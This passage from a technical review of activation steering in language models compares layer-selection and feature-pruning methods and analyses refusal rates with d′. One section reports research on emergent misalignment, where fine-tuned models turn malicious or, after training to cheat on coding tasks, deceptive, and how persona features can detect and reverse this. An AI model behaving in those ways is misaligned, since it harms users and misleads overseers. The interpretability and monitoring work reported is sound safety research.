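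In the multi-layer version, adding the constant made all four scores 1.1 to 6.3 points worse than those of ordinary CorrSteer-A. Cho and colleagues explain that the constant is dense, meaning it changes most of the numbers in the stream, and that its effect builds up across layers and disrupts layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, so when one component makes up a larger share of the stream, the rest becomes smaller after rescaling.

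For example, suppose the informative part of the stream has length 30, and the constant has length 10 and is at right angles to it. Adding the constant once gives a stream of length 31.6, so after rescaling the informative part keeps 95% of its former size. If 25 layers each add the same constant, the total added is 250, and the informative part shrinks to 12% of its former size. In practice, the constants will differ between layers, and the layers will also respond to them, but any similarity between the constants will tend to shrink the informative part in the same way.

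When steering at a single layer lengthens the residual stream vector, the added length may help with answer format. Cho and colleagues think it strengthens existing attention patterns, and they report that too much of it can make the model collapse.

### The best single layer varies between inputs

CorrSteer-S uses the same layer for every question, although the best layer varies from one input to the next. Gadgil and colleagues built a toy model that shows why it varies.

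The toy model has a stream of two numbers, (a, b), and changes negative numbers to zero between layer 1 and layer 2. After some simplification, its score for the desired behaviour is:

u = 2a − 0.75 min(b, 4) + 0.75 max(b − 12, 0) − 1

The contrastive steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. One input starts at (1, −32) and scores 1. Steering at layer 1 moves it to (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0) at layer 2, and the score rises to 3. Steering at layer 2 instead gives (2, 4), and the score falls to 0. A second input starts at (1, 16) and also scores 1. Steering at layer 1 gives (2, 10) and lowers the score to 0, while steering at layer 2 gives (2, 20) and raises it to 6.

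The first input does better at layer 1 because the model changes −38 to zero, which removes the unwanted part of the steering. The second input has no negative number to remove, so all of the steering affects the score. Steering at both layers gives scores of 2 and 3.5, better than no steering but worse than the best single layer for each input. Adding a second vector can therefore undo part of the gain from the first, even when both come from the same contrast set.

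Real users cannot try every layer and keep the best answer, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer for each prompt. For each behaviour, they tried every layer on 400 training questions and labelled each question with its best layer. The network learned to predict this label from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that a separate model produces to summarise the text.

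The table gives average steerability over 13 behaviours, using the slope measure from Tan and colleagues. It covers CAA, which uses one vector for all inputs, and Learn to Steer (L2S), which computes a different vector for each input.

| Vector and model | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer | Top two predicted | Top three predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, Llama 2 7B | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
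| CAA, Qwen-1.5 14B | 1.49 | 1.68 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| L2S, Llama 2 7B | 2.10 | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| L2S, Qwen-1.5 14B | 1.89 | 2.07 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

With CAA, predicting the layer raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. A perfect choice of layer would have raised it by 55% and 86%, so the predictor achieved roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The share of inputs that moved in the intended direction rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama, but only from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. Changing the vector mattered more than predicting the layer, since L2S at a fixed layer did better than CAA at a predicted layer in both models.

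The predictor often missed the best layer, but it could still improve on the fixed layer. Gadgil and colleagues tested the second-, third- and fourth-best layers for each input, and the second and third beat the fixed layer on average. The predictor also helped in Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model with 64 layers. CAA at a fixed layer barely worked in that model, with a steerability of 0.23 and only 52% of inputs moving in the intended direction. Predicting the layer raised these figures to 0.99 and 78%.

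The results for two and three layers are harder to interpret. Gadgil and colleagues describe adding each layer's vector in turn without dividing the strength between the layers, so steering two layers applies about twice the total strength for the same multiplier. If both layers were equally effective and their effects added up, steerability would double. With CAA it rose by only 16% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, so each unit of strength had less effect than it did at one layer. The share of inputs that moved in the right direction rose by less than one percentage point with two layers, and with three it fell below the single-layer figure.

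With L2S, steering a second layer cut steerability by about half. One possible reason is that L2S fits its vector to the state of the unsteered model, and steering the first layer changes that state at the second. But L2S benefited from extra layers on two datasets of longer answers, one about truthfulness and one about safety, so this can't be the full explanation.

On those datasets, steering three layers gave higher steerability than steering a single layer in seven of eight combinations of model, vector and dataset. The test measured the probability the model assigned to a good and a bad reference answer, summed over all their tokens, so it does not show what the steered model would write. The single-layer CAA scores for truthfulness are identical in the two models, at 0.715 for the fixed layer and 0.830 for the predicted one, which suggests a copying error in the results.

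### Choosing several layers for each input

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) studied sets of layers in more detail in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They steered Llama-3 8B Instruct and Aya-Expanse 8B with CAA vectors on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies. Each trait had 100 test questions per model.

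Nelwan and Wicaksono compared four ways of choosing which layers to steer. Two use the same layers for every question about a trait, and two choose layers for each question. The first fixed method is LayerNavigator, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025. It scores layers using the activations already collected to build the steering vectors and picks the highest-scoring ones. The second picks the layers with the highest average effect on the test questions themselves. The first per-question method steers each layer alone and picks those that most raise the probability of the right answer. The second uses a network trained to predict this ranking from the prompt.

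The table gives the average probability of the intended answer across the six traits, in per cent. Without steering, the average was 78% in Llama and 87% in Aya.

| How the layers were chosen | Llama: 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Aya: 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same for all inputs | 81 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Best average effect, same for all inputs | 85 | 86 | 82 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
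| Best for each input, using the answer | 87 | 93 | 95 | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Predicted for each input | 87 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 90 | 90 |

In Llama, adding layers kept helping when the choice of layers depended on the input. With the second fixed set, performance peaked at two layers and then fell below the single-layer result. Whether three layers are better than one therefore depends on how the researcher chooses them. The differences were much smaller in Aya, partly because Aya already gave the intended answer a probability of 99% or more on 80% of its test questions.

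Choosing layers for each input does not require searching every combination. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on each question. On questions with room for improvement, the best set raised the probability of the intended answer in Llama by an average of 32.5 percentage points, while combining the three layers that worked best individually raised it by 31.4. The layers chosen by the predictor, which has no access to the answer, raised it by 30.3. In Aya, the three averages were 21.7, 18.3 and 15.1.

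Many questions did not need a third layer. The exhaustive search had to pick three layers, and it often included one of the model's first three, where steering did almost nothing. This happened for a third of the questions with room for improvement in Llama and for 61% in Aya. When the third layer came from the middle of the model, it added 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya.

The total push rises with the number of layers here too, because each layer receives its full vector. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore repeated the experiments, dividing each vector by the square root of the number of layers, and report that their conclusions did not change. This correction equalises the total push only if the vectors are at right angles. In the middle layers of Llama, where steering had most of its effect, the average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.65. Three vectors of equal length with that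 similarity add up to 2.6 times the length of one. Dividing by √3 still leaves about 1.5 times the single-layer push, so the correction reduces the confound but does not remove it.

The gains from choosing layers per input may also reflect a bias in the steering vectors, which somewhat favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the trait. In Llama, wherever the second fixed set harmed questions whose intended answer was "no", it helped the "yes" questions by roughly 10 to 19 points. A method with access to the intended answer can choose layers that favour it. The trained predictor may do something similar, since a simple classifier given the same prompt embedding could tell "yes" questions from "no" questions almost perfectly.

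Nelwan and Wicaksono have some evidence that the best layers to steer depend on more than the answer word. They took the best layers for one question and used them on another with the same intended answer. Those layers did worse than the second question's own best layers for every trait in both models.

#### When extra layers do damage

Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the fixed set corrupted more right answers as they extended it to more layers. With the best-average-effect set, steering at one layer turned 12 right answers out of 2,400 into wrong ones. Steering at five layers corrupted 249 right answers and corrected only 228 wrong ones, so the model did better without steering.

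Steering more layers also made the models' writing worse. Nelwan and Wicaksono had the steered models explain their answers, then measured the perplexity of the explanations with GPT-2. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text low probability. They counted an increase of more than 100 as a severe failure and found 942 across all their tests. Of these, 915 came from steering one trait in Llama: 30 with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The total length of the stream at the final layer stayed about the same in these failures. They argue that the steering direction instead took up a growing share of the stream and crowded out the rest, much like the decoder constant in the example above.

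They address this by adding layers one at a time. After each addition, the system runs a short test to check whether the probability of the predicted answer is still rising. If it isn't, the system stops and uses the best set of layers found so far. This rule used 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Compared with always using three layers, it kept nearly all of the gain in alignment and cut the average rise in perplexity in Llama from 9.4 to 5.6. The short tests require extra runs of the model for every question, whereas CorrSteer-A only adds vectors that it has already computed.

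This rule suits yes/no questions well because the system can predict the answer and monitor its probability. It is less clear what the system would monitor in a long solution to a maths problem, where CorrSteer-A failed.

### Adjusting the push at every layer

A steering method could also work at every layer, adding only as much as is still needed at each one. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, tested one such method, Linear Semantic Control (LISECO), as a way to make a model continue a story in a different language.

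LISECO trains a linear probe at each layer to tell the source language from the target language. If w is the probe's direction and h is the residual stream, the probe's probability for the target language is σ(w·h), where σ is the logistic function. LISECO looks for the smallest push that raises this probability to a chosen level p:

θ = [log(p / (1 − p)) − w·h] w / |w|²

If the probability is already at least p, the push is zero. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the logarithm, which would be correct if the probe gave the probability of the source language.)

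Suppose w has length 2 and w·h = −3, so the probe gives the target language a probability of 4.7%. To reach 90%, w·h must rise to 2.2, which requires adding a vector of length 2.6 along w. If the next layer's probe then gives 95%, LISECO adds nothing there, whereas steering with a fixed vector would add the full vector again.

Michaelov and colleagues first compared methods on Llama 3.2 1B, applying each either at a single layer or at every layer from a chosen point onward. On average, the two best were LISECO at several layers and the difference in means, the calculation behind CAA, at one layer. This fits the idea that fixed pushes accumulate across layers, while adjusted ones stop once the activations have moved far enough. However, the averages include every strength tried, and for the difference in means these went up to a multiplier of 8, although 1 worked best. High multipliers would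 do the most harm when applied at many layers, so the averages probably understate how well a fixed vector would work at several layers after tuning.

A further comparison tested the two leading methods, LISECO and a single-layer method, on eight models and 12 pairs of languages, with 1,512 test stories per pair. An output counted as a success only if it was in the right language, was closer in meaning to a sensible ending than to a wrong one, and was reasonably fluent. LISECO did better on five models, the single-layer method did better on two (EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B), and there was no clear difference on the eighth. On the same five models, LISECO did better even when it used one setting for every model and the single-layer method had its layer tuned for each.

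That setting required the probe to assign the target language a probability of 0.99999999. In the example above, this would take a push of 10.7 instead of 2.6. The push is still the smallest that meets the requirement, but it may be large.

LISECO guarantees only that the probe's reading will reach the chosen level, so the model may still write in the wrong language. In EuroLLM, the method worked only when steering towards English or from English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a probe can separate two languages accurately along a direction that does not control which one the model writes. Adjusting the strength at each layer prevents unnecessary steering but cannot correct a badly chosen direction.

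## Keeping only the features that pass a steering test

A researcher can catch a badly chosen direction by steering with it on held-out examples of the task and checking whether the answers improve. CorrSteer-P runs such a test on each of its candidates. Two other studies run steering tests on many more candidates, one to make models follow a passage that contradicts their memory and the other to find what makes a model misbehave after fine-tuning.

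### The CorrSteer-P rule

CorrSteer-P steers with each feature of the CorrSteer-A set alone and keeps feature i only if:

Acc_val({i}) > Acc_val(∅)

Acc_val is accuracy on a set of validation questions, and ∅ stands for the unsteered model. The inequality is strict, so CorrSteer-P discards a feature that leaves accuracy unchanged, but one extra right answer is enough to keep a feature. CorrSteer-P then steers with all the surviving features together, though the rule includes no test of the combined set.

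The number of survivors varies a lot between tasks. Cho and colleagues give these counts:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27 of 31 | – |
| MMLU | 24 of 31 | – |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 17 of 31 | 7 of 25 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 14 of 31 | 7 of 25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 of 31 | – |

They conclude that safety tasks need most of the features and specialised tasks need few. But a useless feature can also pass, because one that changes several answers at random will score higher than the unsteered model nearly half the time. The LLaMA counts for BBQ, 14 and 17 of 31, are about what chance would produce, so they don't show that the surviving features are better than the discarded ones. The scores on the test questions are more informative.

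### Pruned and unpruned sets compared

The table gives the percentage correct for CorrSteer-P and CorrSteer-A, with standard deviations over five runs for Gemma (three for GSM8K).

| Benchmark | Gemma, P | Gemma, A | LLaMA, P | LLaMA, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.70 ± 1.22 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 61.73 | 61.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.63 ± 0.13 | 30.93 ± 0.19 | 35.08 | 34.71 |
| SimpleQA | 3.80 ± 0.14 | 3.74 ± 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
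| BBQ, ambiguous | 66.00 ± 2.15 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 87.10 | 86.83 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.48 ± 0.64 | 76.53 ± 0.23 | 90.33 | 90.30 |
| HarmBench | 66.08 ± 20.20 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 15.71 | 17.86 |
| XSTest | 86.46 ± 0.37 | 86.98 ± 1.45 | 62.22 | 58.41 |
| GSM8K | 53.10 ± 0.74 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | – | – |

On Gemma, CorrSteer-A averages higher than CorrSteer-P on five of the eight benchmarks. If we treat the runs as independent, only two of the eight gaps exceed twice their standard error. CorrSteer-A leads by 0.30 points on MMLU-Pro, and CorrSteer-P leads by 3.94 points on ambiguous BBQ. On ambiguous BBQ, CorrSteer-P corrected an average of 1,589 answers and made no correct answers wrong, while CorrSteer-A corrected 801 and made 70 wrong.

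On LLaMA, CorrSteer-P leads on five of seven benchmarks, but by only 0.02 points on MMLU and 0.03 on disambiguated BBQ. Cho and colleagues say it dominates on this model and suggest that the LLaMA features overlap more and so benefit more from pruning. A single run with gaps this small is weak support for that explanation.

The largest LLaMA gap, 3.81 points on XSTest, amounts to 12 prompts out of 315. CorrSteer-P and CorrSteer-S have identical results there, with ten answers corrected and seven broken, so pruning may have left only one feature. It is also unclear which prompts were used for pruning, because the CorrSteer paper lists XSTest as a benchmark for evaluation only. On SimpleQA, CorrSteer-P changed no answers, as would happen if no feature passed. With so few right answers, a feature has little chance of showing an improvement on a small validation set.

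The MMLU-Pro result is better evidence that most of the features are unnecessary. LLaMA scored slightly higher with 5 features than with all 31, and both scores were above the unsteered model's 32.13%.

Cho and colleagues say the BBQ result in Gemma improved because the discarded features were noise for questions about bias. But pruning also weakens the steering, since 7 features move the residual stream less than 25 do. This could also explain the GSM8K result, where CorrSteer-P avoided the collapse that CorrSteer-A probably suffered in one of its runs. Random subsets of the same size would be a useful control. If seven features drawn at random from the 25 did as well as the seven that were kept, the benefit would come from weaker steering.

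CorrSteer's best-known results come from CorrSteer-A, the variant without this test. In their abstract, Cho and colleagues report its gains of 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 points on HarmBench. CorrSteer-P, which applies the test, gains 2.5 and 19.5 points. Yet their descriptions of the method fit only CorrSteer-P. In the same abstract, they say that the method retains features that both correlate with success and improve performance when amplified. In their summary for general readers on the ICML website, they likewise describe amplifying each feature and checking whether performance improves.

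### What 12 prompts can show

For HarmBench, Cho and colleagues use 27% of the prompts to select features, 3% to validate them and 70% for the final test. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so the validation set has about 12, and each prompt is worth 8.3 percentage points. With a refusal rate of 46.6%, the standard error of a score on 12 prompts is:

√(0.466 × 0.534 / 12) ≈ 0.14

That is 14 points, more than half of CorrSteer-A's total gain. The comparison between a feature and the unsteered model is more precise than this, because both answer the same 12 prompts and the difference depends only on prompts where steering changes the outcome. But a single feature may change very few outcomes. The next table gives the probability that a feature passes under four assumptions about its true effect, treating the prompts as independent.

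| Prompts on which the feature adds a refusal | Prompts on which it removes one | True change in refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | −5 points | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 30% |
| 5% | 0% | +5 points | 46% |
| 10% | 0% | +10 points | 72% |

CorrSteer-P would more often reject than keep a feature that raises the refusal rate by 5 points. If all 25 features were useless, as in the second row, about seven would still pass. A larger validation set would help considerably. For such a feature, the standard error of the measured change is √(0.10/n), where n is the number of prompts. With 160 prompts, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, so a true gain of 5 points would be two standard errors from zero.

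Each random seed splits the HarmBench prompts differently, so each run tests the features on a different 12 prompts and may keep different features. This fits the large spread in CorrSteer-P's results, which have a standard deviation of 20.20, compared with 8.84 for CorrSteer-A. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if the two variants were equally variable, CorrSteer-P would look at least this much more variable about 7% of the time.

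The LLaMA count for HarmBench is odd for a related reason. The unsteered model refuses fewer than 1% of the requests, so it would usually refuse none of the 12 validation prompts, and a feature would need only one refusal to pass. Of the 31 features, 27 passed. If the features' results were independent, steering with a typical feature alone would have to produce refusals on about 16% of requests for that many to pass. But steering with all 31 together produced refusals on only 17.86% of the test requests. More likely, the unsteered model was already close to refusing one or two of the validation prompts. Every feature was tested on the same 12 prompts, so steering with almost any feature could have produced the one refusal needed.

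### What testing features alone misses

CorrSteer-P tests each feature by itself, so it may keep features that do harm in combination and discard features that would be useful together. Suppose the model answers correctly only when the total push along some direction is between 5 and 10. Two features that each supply 6 would pass the test, but together they supply 12 and overshoot. Two features that each supply 3 would fail, although together they would supply 6 and succeed.

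This problem occurred on GSM8K. Every feature in the pruned Gemma set had raised the model's score on validation questions, but steering with all of them together scored 53.10%, compared with 54.44% without steering. Either the features interfered with each other or some had passed by luck. Luck is quite possible because the validation set had only 50 questions, so a score on it has a standard error of about 7 points.

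Cho and colleagues intend the test to remove features that conflict with others, but it cannot detect these conflicts because it applies each feature alone. A researcher could look for interactions by starting with the full CorrSteer-A set and removing one feature at a time. This would take 25 validation runs in Gemma, the same number as CorrSteer-P. Building up a set by adding the best remaining feature at each step would take up to 325 runs.

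### Key Path Identification

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions between features to choose which ones to keep. Like SPARE, its method deals with conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, and the paper uses it to steer the model towards the passage. SPARE's mutual information ranking can select more than 50 features in a single layer.

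Zhang and colleagues began by steering Gemma-2 9B with SPARE's features one at a time at layers 30 and 31, using 200 development questions. Most features changed few answers. A few changed more answers alone than SPARE's whole set for that layer did, and the most effective feature at layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information. This suggests that mutual information finds useful features but ranks them poorly. However, the steering strengths also differed, because the single-feature tests used twice the feature's highest recorded activation, while SPARE works from typical activations.

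#### How the method selects features

Key Path Identification takes the following steps, with the settings for Gemma-2 9B:

1. **Candidates.** In each layer from 18 to 36, rank the features by mutual information and take the top ten that are more active when the model follows the passage. This gives up to 190 candidates.
2. **Interactions.** Steer with each candidate alone on ten questions. In that layer and every later one, find the five features whose average activation rises most.
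3. **Graph.** Draw an arrow from the steered candidate to each of those five features that is also a candidate.
4. **In-degree.** Count the arrows that point to each candidate, and rank the candidates by this number.
5. **Key layer.** Steer with each of the top-ranked candidates alone on 200 questions. The layer that contains the most effective one is the key layer.
6. **Path.** Keep the top-ranked candidates in the key layer and in the layers before it, then tune a common strength for the set.

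The quantity in step 2 is the average change in feature v when the researcher steers with feature u:

Δ(u→v) = (1/N) Σₓ [a_v^(u)(x) − a_v(x)]

Here a_v(x) is the activation of v on question x without steering, a_v^(u)(x) is its activation when u is steered, and N is the number of questions.

For example, suppose there are five candidates: A and B at layer 24, C at layer 26, D at layer 28 and E at layer 30. Steering with A raises C, D and E. Steering with either B or C raises D and E, and steering with D raises E. E therefore has an in-degree of 4, D has 3, C has 1, and A and B have 0. If the cut-off leaves C, D and E, and steering with D alone corrects the most answers, then layer 28 is the key layer. The method keeps C and D and drops E, even though E has the highest in-degree.

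The method counts arrows because a feature that many others activate may be where their effects converge. A feature with few incoming arrows may be redundant, or may work mainly by activating a better feature downstream. Features in late layers tend to collect more arrows simply because more layers come before them, and the key-layer step counteracts this bias. Zhang and colleagues also argue that steering features after the key layer adds little, because the effect of steering at the key layer already carries forward to them.

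On Gemma-2 9B, the key layer was 28 for both datasets. The final set had 8 features in layers 24 to 28 for Macnoise and 11 in layers 23 to 28 for NQ-Swap. The sets for the two Llama models had between 10 and 15 features. Building the Gemma graph took 3.9 hours on one GPU, while the whole CorrSteer pipeline took about nine minutes on a much smaller model.

#### Accuracy and side effects

Among questions with a conflict, Zhang and colleagues tested only those on which the unsteered model had ignored the passage, so its accuracy was close to zero. They also tested questions without a conflict that the model already answered correctly, to see how often steering made it answer incorrectly. Each test set had 200 questions, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

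| Model and dataset | Conflict: SPARE | Conflict: key path | No conflict: unsteered | No conflict: SPARE | No conflict: key path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8 | 72.8 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8 | 50.7 | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, Macnoise | 55.7 | 63.8 | 99.3 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, Macnoise | 54.3 | 58.5 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
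| Gemma-2 9B, Macnoise | 43.0 | 75.8 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

The smaller sets did better in every case. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 18% relative to SPARE's accuracy. In absolute terms, the average gain is about 10 percentage points, more than half of which comes from the last row. Without that row, the average gain is 5.6 points.

In that row, SPARE steered layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, so it missed layer 28, where the key features were. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since steering with a large set of features makes it hard to see which layers matter. But it also means the result depends on the choice of layers as well as features. Running SPARE at layers 24 to 28 would help separate the two. SPARE also did its least damage to the other questions in this row, where its accuracy on the conflicts was low, which suggests that it was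 having little effect overall.

The evidence from a third dataset, FaithEval, is more convincing. Its questions come with longer and more elaborate false passages. Applying the selected features without further tuning raised accuracy from 48–52% to 58–61% across all six combinations of model and feature set. SPARE lowered accuracy in five of the six, in one case to 11%.

The method also damaged arithmetic less than SPARE did. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 62.6% to 61.0% with the Macnoise features and to 53.0% with SPARE. Llama-3 8B's score fell from 38.2% to 33.0% with the NQ-Swap features, one point above its score with SPARE.

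In these tests, Zhang and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token on MMLU, SPARE's accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%, about the level of guessing, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. With the key features, accuracy fell by about one or two points in most cases, but by nine in Gemma with the NQ-Swap set. Zhang and colleagues had sometimes chosen a weaker setting than the most effective one because it did better in the side-effect checks, which may explain part of the key features' advantage.

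#### Whether the graph is necessary

In Gemma, the eight Macnoise features together corrected more answers than any one of them alone. This supports steering with a set but doesn't show that in-degree is the best way to choose the set. The missing comparison is with the eight candidates that had the largest effects when steered alone. Choosing features that way would be close to what CorrSteer-P does.

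Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for why the path works. They took an effective feature at layer 28 and looked for the most similar decoder direction in each other layer. Adjacent layers contained close matches, which also steered well. Adding the layer 28 direction at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. Part of a key path may therefore be one direction repeated at several layers, in which case some of the benefit would come from stronger steering overall.

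More distant features seem to work differently. One feature at layer 24 had a strong steering effect, even though it made many attention heads at the next layer attend less to the answer in the passage. Attention to the answer had increased by the layer after the key layer. A researcher who looked only at the feature's immediate effect might have discarded it.

The results also qualify Zhao and colleagues' finding that SPARE needs to subtract features as well as add them. Zhang and colleagues only add features, at 0.9 to 1.5 times their highest recorded activation, but outperform the full version of SPARE. Adding features can evidently be enough when they are well chosen and the steering is strong.

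### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a steering test to find out why a model misbehaves. Betley and colleagues had discovered that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

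They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, then narrowed the features down in two stages. First, they ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. To get a stable ranking, they averaged the increase over nine models, each fine-tuned on a different set of obviously wrong answers. They kept the top 1,000.

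In the second stage, they steered the original model with each of these features and measured how often it gave malicious or unethical answers. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction then reduced their misalignment.

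The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the original ranking. It activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others relate to sarcasm or satire. The ten features ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so a researcher who kept only the ten largest increases in activation would have found only one. CorrSteer-P could miss effective features in the same way because it tests only one candidate per layer.

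This test is also stricter than CorrSteer-P's because it limits incoherence, which a refusal classifier would not detect, and checks that each feature works in both directions and in several fine-tuned models. However, Wang and colleagues measured the steering effects on the same 44 prompts they used for the ranking. Choosing the ten best results out of 1,000 favours lucky ones, so the measured effects are probably somewhat too large. The results in the fine-tuned models partly check for this, because they involve different models, but they use the same prompts.

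On a broader set of prompts, the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Both count as misalignment features if a single score decides which features to keep. A researcher who steered against only the toxic persona feature could leave the factual errors in place.

Wang and colleagues also used the toxic persona feature to monitor training. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the feature's activation rose clearly, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but showed more deception on other tests.

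They describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the features behind the misbehaviour were likely to be among the largest changes in the model. When they dropped the test prompts from the first stage and ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, the four strongest features still appeared in the top 100. The steering stage still needed a known behaviour to measure.

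OpenAI has published two follow-ups. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) introduce latent attribution, a technique for studying misaligned answers. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the original procedure to the features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several of these relate to the persona of a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contribute to aligned behaviour. The first study's main search could not have found them, because it ranked features by increases in activation and steered only with the top-ranked ones.

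## Evidence on reducing unwanted behaviour

A steering test can show that a feature changes a model's behaviour without showing that the change makes the model safer. As with the paired benchmarks described earlier, a rise in refusals or "unknown" answers means little without results on cases where those answers are wrong.

For refusals, signal detection theory combines both kinds of case in one number. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then:

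d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula assumes that the model refuses a request when the request's apparent danger passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. For example, a model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1. If steering raises these shares to 84% and 50%, d′ stays the same, because the model refuses more often but is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The values of d′ below are calculated from published refusal rates.

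### CorrSteer and harmful requests

In Cho and colleagues' main results, CorrSteer-A raised the share of harmful requests refused from 46.6% to 73.8% in Gemma-2 2B and from 0.7% to 17.9% in LLaMA-3.1 8B.

In one example, Gemma was asked for a function to disguise SQL injection, a common attack on databases. The unsteered model wrote the code, while the steered model declined because the code would help attackers. The LLaMA example is less convincing. The steered model claimed not to know how to steal uranium, which withholds help but does not indicate that it recognised the request as harmful.

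The size of the Gemma gain is uncertain. The average over five runs is 27.1 points, but the paper's counts of changed answers give a net gain of 54 refusals on the 280 test requests, or 19.3 points. The gain was 22.9 points in the ablation run but only 14.0 points at normal strength in the strength sweep below, although both seem to use the same random seed. All four figures show an increase, so the direction is much better supported than the size.

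The LLaMA figures also conflict. The unsteered model refused only 2 of the 280 requests, yet the counts of changed answers include 6 requests that it refused before steering but not after. Those counts imply a net gain of 23 refusals, less than half of the 48 in the main results. Even on the higher figure, the steered model refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests.

#### The strength sweep

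Cho and colleagues scaled Gemma's coefficients up and down in a single run, and also measured refusals of harmless requests and accuracy on MMLU. The MMLU scores stay close to the unsteered level, which suggests that the team used the HarmBench features throughout.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 46.4% | 2.37% | 52.21% | 1.89 |
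| 0.5 | 54.64% | 9.47% | 52.31% | 1.43 |
| 1 (normal) | 60.36% | 21.89% | 52.00% | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 60.36% | 36.69% | 51.37% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 7.50% | 6.51% | 49.89% | 0.07 |

At normal strength, refusals rose by 14.0 points on harmful requests and by 19.5 points on harmless ones. The fall in d′ from 1.89 to 1.04 means that steering made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as lowering its threshold for refusing. The unsteered value is imprecise because it depends on only four refusals of harmless prompts, but the drop is still about three times its standard error. XSTest prompts are deliberately easy to mistake for dangerous ones, so over-refusal in ordinary use would probably be lower.

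At double strength, the model refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same low rate, which Cho and colleagues describe as model collapse. MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so a test with one-letter answers can miss severe damage to longer answers.

Cho and colleagues call normal strength "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on another, but this is also true of half strength and no steering. Over-refusal rises to 21.9%, nine times the unsteered rate, though they describe it as low. The sweep is better evidence of a general shift towards refusing than of the targeted safety improvement they infer.

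#### Why XSTest accuracy can hide over-refusal

In the main results, Gemma's overall XSTest accuracy hardly changed, rising from 86.35% to 86.98%. This does not establish that over-refusal stays low, because the score combines harmless prompts answered with dangerous prompts refused. An accuracy of 86.35% means 43 errors on 315 prompts. If 4 of these are refusals of harmless prompts, the other 39 are dangerous prompts that the model answered. If steering then made the model refuse 33 more prompts of each kind, accuracy would stay at 86.35%, but the model would refuse 37 of the 169 harmless prompts instead of 4.

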